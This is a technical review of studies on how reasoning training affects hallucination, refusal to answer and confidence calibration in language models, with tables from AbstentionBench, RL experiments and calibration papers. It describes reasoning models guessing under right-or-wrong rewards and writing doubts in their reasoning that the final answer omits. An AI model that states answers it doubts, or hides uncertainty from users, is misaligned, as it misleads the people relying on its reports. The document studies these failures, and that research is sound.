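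A fixed penalty for wrong answers in training therefore sets a fixed confidence threshold, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) recommends that tests state a confidence threshold $t$ in their instructions and set the penalty from it. Each wrong answer would lose $t/(1-t)$ points, which is 9 points for a threshold of 90%.

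Few tests give credit for declining to answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA and MATH among the widely cited benchmarks that give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so the best strategy on them is to answer every question. Reasoning training creates the same incentive because, according to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), almost all successful RL for reasoning uses a right-or-wrong reward.

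Under such a reward, GRPO discourages declining exactly as much as answering incorrectly. The training problems also all have solutions, so training includes no cases in which declining is the right response.

Distillation can teach the same habit without RL. DeepSeek's reasoning examples include only correct answers, so none of them respond "I don't know" to a problem that has a solution.

### AbstentionBench

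In June 2025, a team at Meta released *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of over 35,000 prompts drawn from 20 datasets. It sorts the questions that a model should decline into six kinds. The table gives an example of each kind and the "abstention recall" of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share of such questions that it declined.

| Kind | Example | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
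| Answer unknown | The host of the 2050 Olympics | 79 |
| False premise | When George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* | 53 |
| Stale | The current audience score of a television series | 95 |
| Subjective | The most innovative inventor alive | 73 |
| Missing context | Which of two students wants to study science, given only that both saw a counselor | 69 |
| Unclear intent | When "we" last missed a basketball tournament, with no team named | 82 |

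Declining here includes answering "I don't know", asking for a missing detail, correcting a false premise and adding a clear caveat. The benchmark excludes safety refusals, the kind that DeepSeek blamed for R1's score on Chinese SimpleQA.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also served as the judge of whether each response counted as declining. Its decisions matched human labels on 88% of a test sample, but the sample contained only responses from GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, neither of which is a reasoning model. The judge's prompt included the label showing whether the model should decline, which may have biased its decisions towards that label. Any such bias would affect the absolute scores more than comparisons between models.

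Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the instruct models from which their training had started.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions (%) | Abstention recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 78 | 66 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 81 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 75 | 71 |
| s1.1-32B | 80 | 43 |

The distilled Llama model answered about 54% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 34% for its counterpart. For s1.1-32B, the figure was 57%, compared with 29% for its counterpart. Recall therefore fell by 20 percentage points in the first pair and 28 in the second. The paper's headline figure, a 24% drop, is the average of the two, so it is also in percentage points.

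The benchmark also measures abstention precision, the share of a model's refusals that were appropriate. This precision was close to 100% for most models on most datasets, so the instruct models did not achieve their higher recall by declining everything.

Both reasoning models also declined less often on mathematics and science, the subjects closest to their training. For these tests, Kirichenko and colleagues took standard problems and deleted everything before the final question.

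These are cleaner before-and-after comparisons than most on SimpleQA, but neither reasoning model had RL after SFT on reasoning text. The study's best evidence about RL comes from Tülu 3, a series of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. RL with verifiable rewards lowered recall from 53% to 51% in the 8B model and from 67% to 66% in the 70B model. SFT on reasoning text therefore seems to have done far more damage than RL. However, Tülu's RL stage hardly changed accuracy either, so a longer RL run aimed at reasoning might well do more harm.

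A reasoning model can be about as good at declining to answer as a non-reasoning model. OpenAI's o1 had a recall of 66%, three points below GPT-4o and level with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

### Doubts that the final answer leaves out

In their reasoning text, reasoning models often mention a problem that they leave out of the final answer. One question asked how fast the top of a ladder was sliding down a wall at a height of 3 metres, but gave neither the ladder's length nor the speed of its foot. In its reasoning, s1.1-32B wrote several times that the length was missing, then tried lengths of 5 and 6 metres and tried working backwards from the four answer options. Its final answer was 6√2 metres per second, with no caveat.

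When the judge read the reasoning as well as the answer, recall rose but precision fell, because the models also express doubt about questions they can answer. Doubt in the reasoning is therefore an unreliable sign that a question has no answer, especially for s1.1-32B, whose training encouraged it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work.

The test procedure may have caused some of the overconfident answers. Kirichenko and colleagues limited the reasoning to about 4,000 tokens. For s1.1-32B, they then added the words "Final Answer:" before the model continued, a cue that encourages a definite answer. The instruct models received no such cue. But the cue can't explain all of the results, because s1.1-32B declined fewer of the unanswerable word problems as the reasoning limit rose from 512 to 4,096 tokens, although the cue stayed the same.

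A later study, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern without the cue. The researchers compared reasoning and instruct versions of six models, including Qwen3-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B, and let each response run up to 10,000 tokens. In the prompt, they warned the models that information might be missing and told them to stop and decline as soon as they detected a gap.

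The instruct models were better at declining unanswerable questions than at answering the others, while the reasoning models were better at answering than at declining. Better answers alone would also widen this gap, so its size overstates how much reasoning training reduced refusals. The reasoning models first mentioned missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning but continued anyway.

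Models that fail to decline an unanswerable question don't always make up an answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) sorted responses to such questions into correct refusals, made-up answers and a separate kind of failure, "cognitive fixation".

| Model | Declined (%) | Made-up answer (%) | Cognitive fixation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9 | 27.8 | 55.3 |
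| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1 | 25.0 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 | 16.6 | 36.3 |

Only about a third of each model's failures were made-up answers. A test that forces a final answer may turn some of the other failures into false answers, so a fall in abstention recall does not directly measure how much more a model would fabricate in normal use.

### Unanswerable questions and unknown facts

Models decline to answer some kinds of unanswerable question much more often than others. The models tested in AbstentionBench declined almost every time on one set of questions that nobody can answer, but almost never on a set of medical questions with the patient's details removed.

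Tsvilodub and colleagues found that small reasoning models declined 46% of questions that were subjective or had a false premise, compared with 69% of the other unanswerable questions.

Some of these failures are closer to factual fabrication than others. Assuming a length for the ladder is unjustified, but it doesn't involve misremembering anything. Accepting a false premise can lead a model directly to state false facts. When asked about Orwell and *Tom Sawyer*, the instruct model OLMo-7B replied that Orwell began the novel in 1938, and it also gave publishers and publication dates.

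The typical SimpleQA question has an answer that the model may not know. None of the six kinds covers such questions, though the stale questions come closest. Evidence about unknown facts is more mixed. In Kini and colleagues' test, distilled models declined far fewer questions about recent news than instruct models did, but in Zhao and colleagues' test, Qwen3-8B declined far more SimpleQA questions when reasoning was switched on.

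These two results are compatible because Kini and colleagues compared models with different training, while Zhao and colleagues used one set of weights and told the model to decline when unsure. Reasoning training may make a model less likely to decline by default, but a chain of thought can still help it follow an instruction to decline. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that instructions describing when to decline raised recall in both reasoning and instruct models, with little loss of precision.

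### Reinforcement learning on mathematics

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) ran the most direct test of RL in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained two base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and two instruct models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else.

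The test of refusals used competition problems that OpenAI's o3-mini had rewritten so that they no longer had an answer, for example by deleting a key fact or making it vague. In one rewritten problem, someone erases one of a set of consecutive numbers on a blackboard, and the solver must find the erased number from the average of the rest, without being told where the numbers start or how many there are. After ordinary RL, a model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

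Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's rewrites and judged about 87% to be sound. The test set contains only 246 problems that people had verified. The researchers also used 600 unanswerable word problems from an existing set, UMWP, and 1,032 unanswerable factual questions from another, SelfAware, such as where all aliens are located.

All four models declined less often after RL on all three tests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was already answering most of the UMWP problems it should have declined, and RL lowered the share it declined from 30% to 8%.

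The scoring was much stricter than in AbstentionBench. Every prompt told the model to put "I don't know" in its answer box if it didn't know, and only that exact phrase counted. A model that pointed out the missing information in other words got no credit, so some of the fall could be because models used the phrase less often, rather than because they became worse at spotting the problem.

### Adding unanswerable questions to the training

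Shi, Zhao and Song then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. Each cell in the table shows two results, the first after ordinary RL and the second after RL that included the unanswerable problems.

| Model | UMWP declined (%) | Rewritten problems declined (%) | SelfAware declined (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
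| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 73 | 1 → 94 | 90 → 88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 2 → 90 | 9 → 99 | 90 → 85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 0 → 75 | 1 → 70 | 83 → 79 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 0 → 1 | 16 → 35 | 80 → 80 |

The mixture worked well for the three larger models, though their accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell by two to five points. The smallest model learned to decline reliably only when the share of unanswerable problems rose to 30%.

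A variant of the guessing arithmetic helps to explain why the share matters. Let $q$ be the probability that a question has no answer, and $p$ the model's chance of solving it if it does. Declining earns $q$ on average and answering earns $(1-q)p$, so declining pays when

$$p < \frac{q}{1-q}.$$

If the model can't tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones, $q$ is the share of unanswerable problems in the training set. When that share is 1%, declining is the better choice only if the chance of solving a problem is below about 1%. At 10%, the threshold is about 11%, and at 50%, declining is always better. The results fit this pattern. The 1% mixture had little effect on refusals, while the 50% mixture lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems from about 55% to 45%. A model can avoid this trade-off by learning to recognise unanswerable problems. The larger models' results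 suggest that they partly did, since the 10% mixture produced high refusal rates with little loss of accuracy.

This reward still gives no credit for "I don't know" when a problem has an answer the model can't find. The training therefore mainly teaches a model to spot defective questions rather than to judge the limits of its own knowledge.

### From mathematics to factual questions

The SelfAware results show that mathematics training also affects how models respond to questions outside mathematics. Ordinary RL lowered the refusal rate on these factual questions, and the 10% mixture raised it to between 70% and 99% in the larger models. Shi, Zhao and Song conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge.

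That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because every answerable question in the tests was mathematical. A model that declined all factual questions, even easy ones, would have scored 100% on the factual test. The original SelfAware collection also includes questions with known answers, and testing the trained models on those would show how selective their refusals were. Testing them on SimpleQA, and counting right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, would be better still. Other groups have since trained models by directly rewarding them for declining factual questions.

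Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) provides some evidence from a full training pipeline. It includes scores for Qwen3-32B on CounterFactQA, an in-house test of whether the model can identify questions that aren't factual and avoid making up answers to them.

| Training completed | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| RL on reasoning problems | 50.4 | Not available |
| SFT on answers with and without reasoning | 61.3 | 64.3 |
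| RL on general tasks | 68.1 | 66.4 |

Alibaba reports no score from before the RL on reasoning problems, so its results don't show whether that stage made the model worse at this test. The two later stages raised the score with reasoning on by 17.7 points, while accuracy on AIME 2024 fell only from 83.8% to 81.4%. The full R1 also had RL on general tasks, but Kirichenko and colleagues tested only a distilled version, which didn't have that training.

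## Errors in the reasoning text and loss of calibration

Yao and colleagues propose that RL-only and distilled models are less accurate because their reasoning text goes wrong in characteristic ways and because training damages their calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Both problems appear in the models they examined, but neither explains much of the loss in accuracy. Other groups found that reasoning training can improve calibration, and one of them published refusal counts, which the main accuracy comparisons lack.

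### Flaw repetition and think-answer mismatch

In "flaw repetition", the chain of thought repeats the same faulty idea, sometimes in new words, until the model runs out of space. DeepMath-Zero did this when asked what a character in *House of the Dragon* says about living in fear. It wrote the same false line of dialogue over and over and never gave an answer.

In "think-answer mismatch", the final answer disagrees with the reasoning. Asked which musician founded the Red Hot Peppers, a distilled Qwen model settled on Freddie Keppard in its reasoning but wrote that it wasn't entirely confident. It then answered Fred Hager without expressing any doubt. Yao and colleagues list Freddie Keppard as the correct answer, but the Red Hot Peppers were Jelly Roll Morton's band, so the reasoning was wrong too.

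Qwen3-32B checked the wrong answers of one model from each pipeline for the two behaviours. The distilled model is listed as the 32B version in the paper's text but as the 7B version in its table.

| Share of wrong answers (%) | SimpleQA: flaw repetition | SimpleQA: mismatch | TriviaQA: flaw repetition | TriviaQA: mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B (SFT and RL) | 5.6 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 1.0 |
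| DeepMath-Zero (RL-only) | 17.8 | 4.6 | 14.7 | 4.3 |
| Distilled Qwen model | 9.7 | 1.0 | 17.9 | 1.7 |

Most wrong answers show neither behaviour, including at least 77% of DeepMath-Zero's and 93% of GLM-4-Z1-32B's on SimpleQA. Many of these may be what *Mechanistic Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* calls "reasoning hallucination", reasoning that is coherent but factually wrong. Faulty reasoning steps were also the most common cause of the R1 errors that Li and Ng classified.

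By a rough calculation, the two behaviours explain little of DeepMath-Zero's loss of accuracy on TriviaQA. The model failed 65.6% of the questions, and at most 19.0% of those failures, or 12.5% of all questions, involved either behaviour. Its accuracy was 20.1 points below its base model's, so a gap of more than 7 points would remain even if all those responses had been correct. If they had been correct only as often as its other responses, its accuracy would have risen by about 5 points.

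Flaw repetition is also weak evidence of fabrication, since a model stuck in a loop gives no answer. Yao and colleagues suggest that such a model has the fact stored but can't retrieve it in time. They didn't test this, though they could have cut the loop short and asked for an answer.

They found neither behaviour in the base models Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B. This result is nearly guaranteed, because a base model that copies the format of three short solved examples writes little or no reasoning, so it has little chance to repeat or contradict itself.

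### Calibration measured by repeated sampling

A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. Yao and colleagues measured confidence by asking each TriviaQA question ten times and taking the most common answer. If seven of the ten responses agreed on it, the model's confidence was 70%.

They summarised the results as an expected calibration error. This involves sorting the questions into groups (or "bins") by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, with larger groups counting for more. For $M$ groups containing $n_1, \ldots, n_M$ of the $n$ questions,

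$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{accuracy}_m - \mathrm{confidence}_m\bigr|.$$

In an invented example with 100 questions:

| Confidence | Questions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.20 |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.10 |
| 40% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 0 |

The error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.13. A model can have a low error even if its confidence is no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. For example, a model that is 70% confident in every answer and right 70% of the time has an error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check.

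The results for four models follow the same split between pipelines as the accuracy scores.

| Reasoning model | Pipeline | Base model's error | Reasoning model's error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | SFT and RL | 0.146 | 0.120 | −0.026 |
| DeepMath-Zero | RL-only | 0.114 | 0.156 | +0.042 |
| Qwen3-14B | Distillation-only | 0.110 | 0.183 | +0.073 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distillation-only | 0.112 | 0.127 | +0.015 |

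The evidence that SFT followed by RL improves calibration comes from a single model, GLM-4-Z1-32B, whose base was the worst calibrated of the four. After training, its calibration error was almost the same as that of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. It counts as an improvement, while R1-Distill-Qwen-14B counts as damaged, mainly because its base model had a higher calibration error.

Changes in calibration don't correspond to changes in accuracy either. Qwen3-14B had the largest rise in calibration error, yet it was slightly more accurate on TriviaQA than its base model. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B had the smallest rise and lost 5.7 points of accuracy. If poor calibration caused the fabrication, Qwen3-14B should have lost more accuracy than R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

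About 34% of DeepMath-Zero's answers were right, and its calibration error was 0.156. Calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy, so the model's average confidence can't have been much above 50%. It therefore probably wasn't repeating the same false answers with near certainty. RL may still have contributed to the rise in error. According to studies cited in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, RL reduces the variety of a model's outputs, which would make the ten responses agree more often whether or not they were right.

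Sampling settings are another complication, because they differed within some pairs and directly affect how often ten responses agree. Yao and colleagues don't explain how they counted responses that never reached an answer. If they counted "no answer" as an answer, a model that looped endlessly in all ten responses would appear completely confident in a wrong answer.

### The hidden-state probe

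A model might lose the ability to express its uncertainty while still representing it internally. To test this, Yao and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict whether a model would answer a TriviaQA question correctly from its hidden state at the question's last token. They trained the probe on 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest. They report that it did worse on RL-only and distilled models than on their counterparts, and conclude that these models had lost the information about their uncertainty.

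The published table probably doesn't contain probe results. Nine of its ten accuracies exactly match the models' own TriviaQA scores, and the tenth is the unexplained second figure for MiMo-7B-Base. The table lists an accuracy of 15.5% for the MiMo-7B-RL-Zero probe, but a probe that always predicted "wrong" would have scored about 84.5%, because the model answered that share of the questions wrongly.

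A broken probe that always predicted "correct" would have a score equal to the model's accuracy, but only if both were measured on the same questions. On a random fifth of TriviaQA, the two figures would typically differ by several tenths of a point, so nine exact matches are very unlikely. The most likely explanation is that the accuracy scores ended up in the wrong table. In November 2025, the computer-science bibliography DBLP still listed the paper by Yao and colleagues only as a preprint, with no journal or conference version that might have corrected it.

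Other work suggests that reasoning models keep useful information about correctness in their hidden states, though it can be hard to extract. *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA. Simple probes gave mixed results when the model had written out its reasoning, and sometimes did worse than without it. The researchers then slightly disturbed the hidden state at the end of the reasoning, let the model answer again, and recorded whether the answer changed. They used these results to train a small network that separates stable answers from unstable ones. With this network, detection of false answers reached 86.64%, an improvement of 19.79% over the original hidden states.

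Qwen3-8B learned to reason from larger models, so this evidence suggests that a distilled model can retain the information that Yao and colleagues believed was lost. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* similarly found that, in models that predict future events, probes of internal activity were much better calibrated than the models' forecasts. Neither study compared a reasoning model with the model it started from, so some of the information could still have been lost in training.

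### Changes to the weights

Yao and colleagues also considered whether larger changes to a model's weights cause more fabrication. They measured the average absolute difference between corresponding weights in each reasoning model and its base model. It was about 0.0115 for GLM-4-Z1-32B, 0.0034 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 0.0016 for Qwen3-14B and 0.00004 for DeepMath-Zero.

GLM-4-Z1-32B's weights changed by far the most, but it lost no accuracy. DeepMath-Zero's weights changed nearly 300 times less, but it lost a third of its correct answers on TriviaQA. In their discussion, Yao and colleagues reasonably conclude that the size of the change can't fully explain fabrication. In their conclusion, they propose nearly the reverse, that distillation alone and RL alone change the weights less, which may explain the fabrication. The two distilled models don't fit this explanation, because R1-Distill-Qwen-14B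 changed more than Qwen3-14B and lost more accuracy.

The comparison is rough because the models come from different families, and a difference of 0.001 matters more in a model with smaller weights. The overall figure for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B is also higher than the figure for any of the three weight groups listed with it, which is hard to explain if it is a simple average. In controlled experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues also found that weight changes predicted forgetting poorly.

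### Asking models how confident they are

One way to measure a model's confidence with less compute is to ask the model for it. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used this method to compare reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with instruct counterparts. Each model answered 1,000 questions per test and chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The paper reports that the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons.

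The table gives the calibration error on TriviaQA and NonambigQA, another set of short factual questions. The last column comes from a second experiment, in which models wrote a probability as a plain number.

| Counterpart → reasoning model | TriviaQA | NonambigQA | NonambigQA, plain number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.374 → 0.380 |
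| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct → Skywork-OR1-32B | 0.129 → 0.052 | 0.297 → 0.219 | Not tested |
| GLM-4-32B → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.217 → 0.306 |
| EXAONE-3.5-32B → EXAONE-Deep-32B | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.357 → 0.330 |

The table leaves out QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B because their results are identical in every table that includes both, so at least one set must be wrong. Qwen3-32B probably did improve, though. In a test that didn't include QwQ-32B, where models chose from verbal labels without numbers, Qwen3-32B's error on TriviaQA was 0.169 with reasoning off and 0.079 with it on.

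The improvement depends on the form of the question. When the models stated their confidence as plain numbers, two of the three reasoning models in the table were worse calibrated than their counterparts on NonambigQA. All three were still better than their counterparts at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had a 77% chance of giving a random right answer more confidence than a random wrong one, compared with 67% for its counterpart.

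The calibration benefit seems to come from the reasoning text. In one example, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had to name the Athenian reformer who set up the council of 500. Its answer was Cleisthenes throughout, but its confidence fell when it considered Pericles and rose again when it rejected him. When Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 remove such alternatives from the model's reasoning, leaving only text that supported the final answer, calibration error on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.161. This edit is harsh because it deletes the evidence against the answer. But they also improved calibration without any training, by showing the instruct model GLM-4-32B three examples of the distilled model's reasoning, which cut its error from 0.150 to 0.029.

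These findings don't directly contradict those of Yao and colleagues, who compared reasoning models with base models and measured agreement between samples. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models are well calibrated on that kind of measure. Instruct models often overstate their confidence when asked to report it. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct chose one of the top two confidence levels for over 80% of TriviaQA questions. Reasoning training therefore has more room to worsen calibration relative to base models and to improve it relative to instruct models.

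### Calibration on harder questions

Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, also asked models for their confidence, but on SimpleQA questions, and found that distilled models were worse calibrated than instruct models. They also tested DeepCoder-14B and Skywork-OR1-32B, whose developers had applied RL to the distilled models. The calibration error below covers only questions the model attempted. The refusal counts combine SimpleQA with FreshQA, a much smaller test that includes questions with false premises.

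| Model | SimpleQA correct (%) | SimpleQA calibration error | Questions declined, both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 6.0 | 0.625 | 1,136 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.7 | 0.719 | 102 |
| DeepCoder-14B | 5.3 | 0.705 | 103 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 5.3 | 0.623 | 2,492 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 7.3 | 0.702 | 76 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 6.8 | 0.624 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.4 | 0.515 | 480 |
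| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.7 | 0.324 | 81 |

R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was better calibrated than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in one study and worse in the other. Question difficulty probably explains much of the difference. Yoon and colleagues found that the distilled model rarely states a confidence below 55%. This makes it well calibrated on TriviaQA, where it is right 73% of the time, less so on NonambigQA (49%), and very badly calibrated on SimpleQA (7%). Its good result on TriviaQA is therefore partly because the test's difficulty happens to match the model's usual confidence.

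The two models also attempted different sets of questions, since the instruct model declined many hard ones. On questions both models answered, the gap between them shrank from 0.079 to about 0.05.

RL after distillation lowered the calibration error by 0.014 in the 14B model and 0.078 in the 32B model. These comparisons isolate the effect of RL better than any in Yao and colleagues' study, because each developer started from the distilled model in the table. RL didn't raise SimpleQA accuracy in either model, so adding an RL stage on code or mathematics is not enough to produce the accuracy gains that Yao and colleagues associate with the full pipeline.

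R1 was much better calibrated than V3, but this result depends on the prompt. When Zeng and colleagues asked for the answer first and the confidence in a second message, R1's calibration error rose to 0.551, above V3's 0.500. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that R1 and three closed reasoning models were typically overconfident, often stating over 85% confidence in wrong answers, and that more reasoning made them more overconfident. R1 became better calibrated when a second pass looked for flaws in its reasoning. The study did not test non-reasoning counterparts, so it does not show whether reasoning training caused the overconfidence.

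### Refusals and false answers

Judging by the refusal counts, R1 does not beat V3 on SimpleQA only by guessing more. Guessing could explain the whole rise from V3's 21.4% to R1's 29.7% only if V3 had declined at least 28% of the questions. It declined at most 11%, assuming all 480 of its refusals were on SimpleQA. On the questions from both tests that both models attempted, R1 was right 34.6% of the time and V3 27.5%, even though the prompt invited V3 to reason step by step as well.

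R1 also guessed more than V3. It was right on only 11.4% of the questions that it attempted and V3 declined. Across the two tests, R1's increase in correct answers nearly matched its decrease in refusals, so it gave roughly 30 more false answers than V3 on nearly 5,000 questions. That gap is too small to count as a difference, because Zeng and colleagues excluded up to 1.5% of responses for not following instructions.

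The distilled models look far worse by this count. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B declined 2,416 fewer questions than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct but gave only about 90 more correct answers, so it gave about 2,300 more false ones. The 14B distilled model gave nearly 1,100 more false answers than its instruct counterpart. On SimpleQA accuracy alone, the 32B distilled model would rank above its instruct counterpart.

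Distillation may not have removed a tendency to decline questions, since both distilled models started from base models that had never learned to decline. But a user choosing between the released models would still get far more false answers from the distilled ones. Applying RL to the distilled models afterwards barely changed how often they declined.

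## How the reward affects fabrication

Most reasoning models learned from a reward that checks only the final answer. Li and Ng offer a mathematical explanation of why such a reward would cause fabrication, but each of its three parts has a serious gap. Experiments that change the reward or the training questions are more informative. They show that RL that includes factual questions can reduce false answers, and in one of them, RL on mathematics alone made two small models less truthful.

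### Noise in the training signal

Li and Ng analyse a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. In the simplest form of RL, a wrong answer then leaves the model unchanged, while a right answer becomes more probable. Suppose that the model is right with probability $p$ and that each right answer produces an update $v$. The average update and its variance are

$$\text{mean} = p\,v, \qquad \text{variance} = p(1-p)\,\lVert v \rVert^2.$$

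They conclude that the variance is "extremely high" when $p$ is small, which makes training unstable. Their formula gives the opposite result. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.01, so the variance shrinks as right answers become rarer. What grows is the noise relative to the signal, as their proof briefly acknowledges. The standard deviation divided by the size of the mean is

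$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},$$

which is 1 at $p = 0.5$ and about 10 at $p = 0.01$.

Hard questions therefore give a noisy signal, but averaging over 100 answers lowers the ratio at $p = 0.01$ to about 1. The noise also falls as the model improves. If R1-Zero's AIME scores are a rough guide to its performance on the training problems, its ratio fell from 2.3 to 0.5 during training.

GRPO handles rare right answers differently. At $p = 0.01$, a group of eight answers contains no right one 92% of the time. The model then learns nothing from the question, which wastes computation but doesn't teach it anything false.

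Noise from an unstable training run could damage a model's grammar or arithmetic as easily as its recall of facts. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect more false statements from a model whose mathematics is improving.

### Randomness in the model's outputs

Li and Ng also argue that training must keep the model's entropy high. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible outputs. They reason that a model that is rarely right has to keep trying unlikely answers to find one that earns a reward, and that many of those answers will be false.

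The proof assumes most of what it is supposed to show. It requires every output in some unexplored set to have at least a small probability $\epsilon$, which implies a minimum entropy. But a right-or-wrong reward doesn't impose this requirement. The requirement also can't hold for more than $1/\epsilon$ outputs, because their probabilities would add up to more than 1. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, it covers at most 1,000 outputs, a tiny fraction of the answers a language model could write.

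In practice, RL seems to reduce the variety of a model's outputs, as the calibration studies suggested. High entropy wouldn't necessarily mean more fabrication either, because a model could spread its probability over many wordings of one true answer or of "I don't know."

### Confidently wrong answers

The last part of the theory is that a model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so it gets no signal to change. This is true, but it doesn't show that training leads a model into that state. Li and Ng note that the state is a local minimum of the expected reward, since any small increase in the probability of a right answer would raise that reward. RL updates increase the expected reward on average, so they tend to move a model away from such a state, however slowly.

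The theorem helps explain why RL leaves existing errors uncorrected. It fits Yang and colleagues' finding that RL rarely corrected a model's answer to a question if the right answer had never appeared in the model's samples. But RL would also leave a model that always replies "I don't know" unchanged, so the argument gives no reason to expect fabrication rather than abstention.

Rewarding only correct answers gives a model a reason to guess, because a lucky guess earns a reward and declining never does. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a theorem about this incentive. If training only maximises correct answers, the rate at which the model declines answerable questions tends to zero, whereas if training only minimises false answers, the model eventually declines everything. The theorem describes the limit of training and depends on idealised assumptions about how a model uses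 evidence, which held in over 80% of the cases the researchers checked.

This theory doesn't cover distillation, so it can't explain the low scores of the four distilled models that Li and Ng compared with their counterparts.

### Checking each sentence of the reasoning

Li and Ng designed Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO) to stop GRPO from reinforcing false statements in reasoning that ends in a right answer. For each factual question, it works as follows:

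1. The model writes eight responses, each with reasoning and a final answer.
2. A verification model, HHEM-2.1, compares each sentence of the reasoning with relevant passages from Wikipedia. A sentence scores +1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. Filler such as "Wait" scores 0.
3. The reward is 1 or 0 for the final answer, plus the average sentence score.
4. GRPO turns the rewards into one advantage per response. FSPO then reverses the sign for any sentence that disagrees with it: a contradicted sentence in an above-average response, or a supported sentence in a below-average one.

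In a hypothetical example, a response has the right answer and four sentences that score +1, +1, 0 and −1. Its reward is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. If this gives the response an advantage of +0.8, the contradicted sentence (−1) gets −0.8 instead and becomes less probable, while the other three become more probable.

Li and Ng trained with FSPO on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and a similar dataset, each requiring several facts to answer, and with ordinary GRPO on 8,523 mathematics problems. Each cell below gives the score before training, then after.

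| Starting model | TruthfulQA (%) | HaluEval (%) | HalluQA (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 39.5 → 52.0 | 35.7 → 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 32.0 → 50.0 | 51.6 → 74.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 | 33.1 → 68.3 |

These large gains show that RL doesn't have to make a model less truthful. But some of the improvement on HaluEval probably comes from practice, because its questions come from HotpotQA, one of the two training sources, and the training prompts required the same answer tags as the test. All three models also began at or below the 50% expected from guessing, so they may simply have learned to give a usable answer. Consistent with this, HaluEval accuracy improved as factual questions were added up to 2,000, but was mediocre with 4,000 or 8,000.

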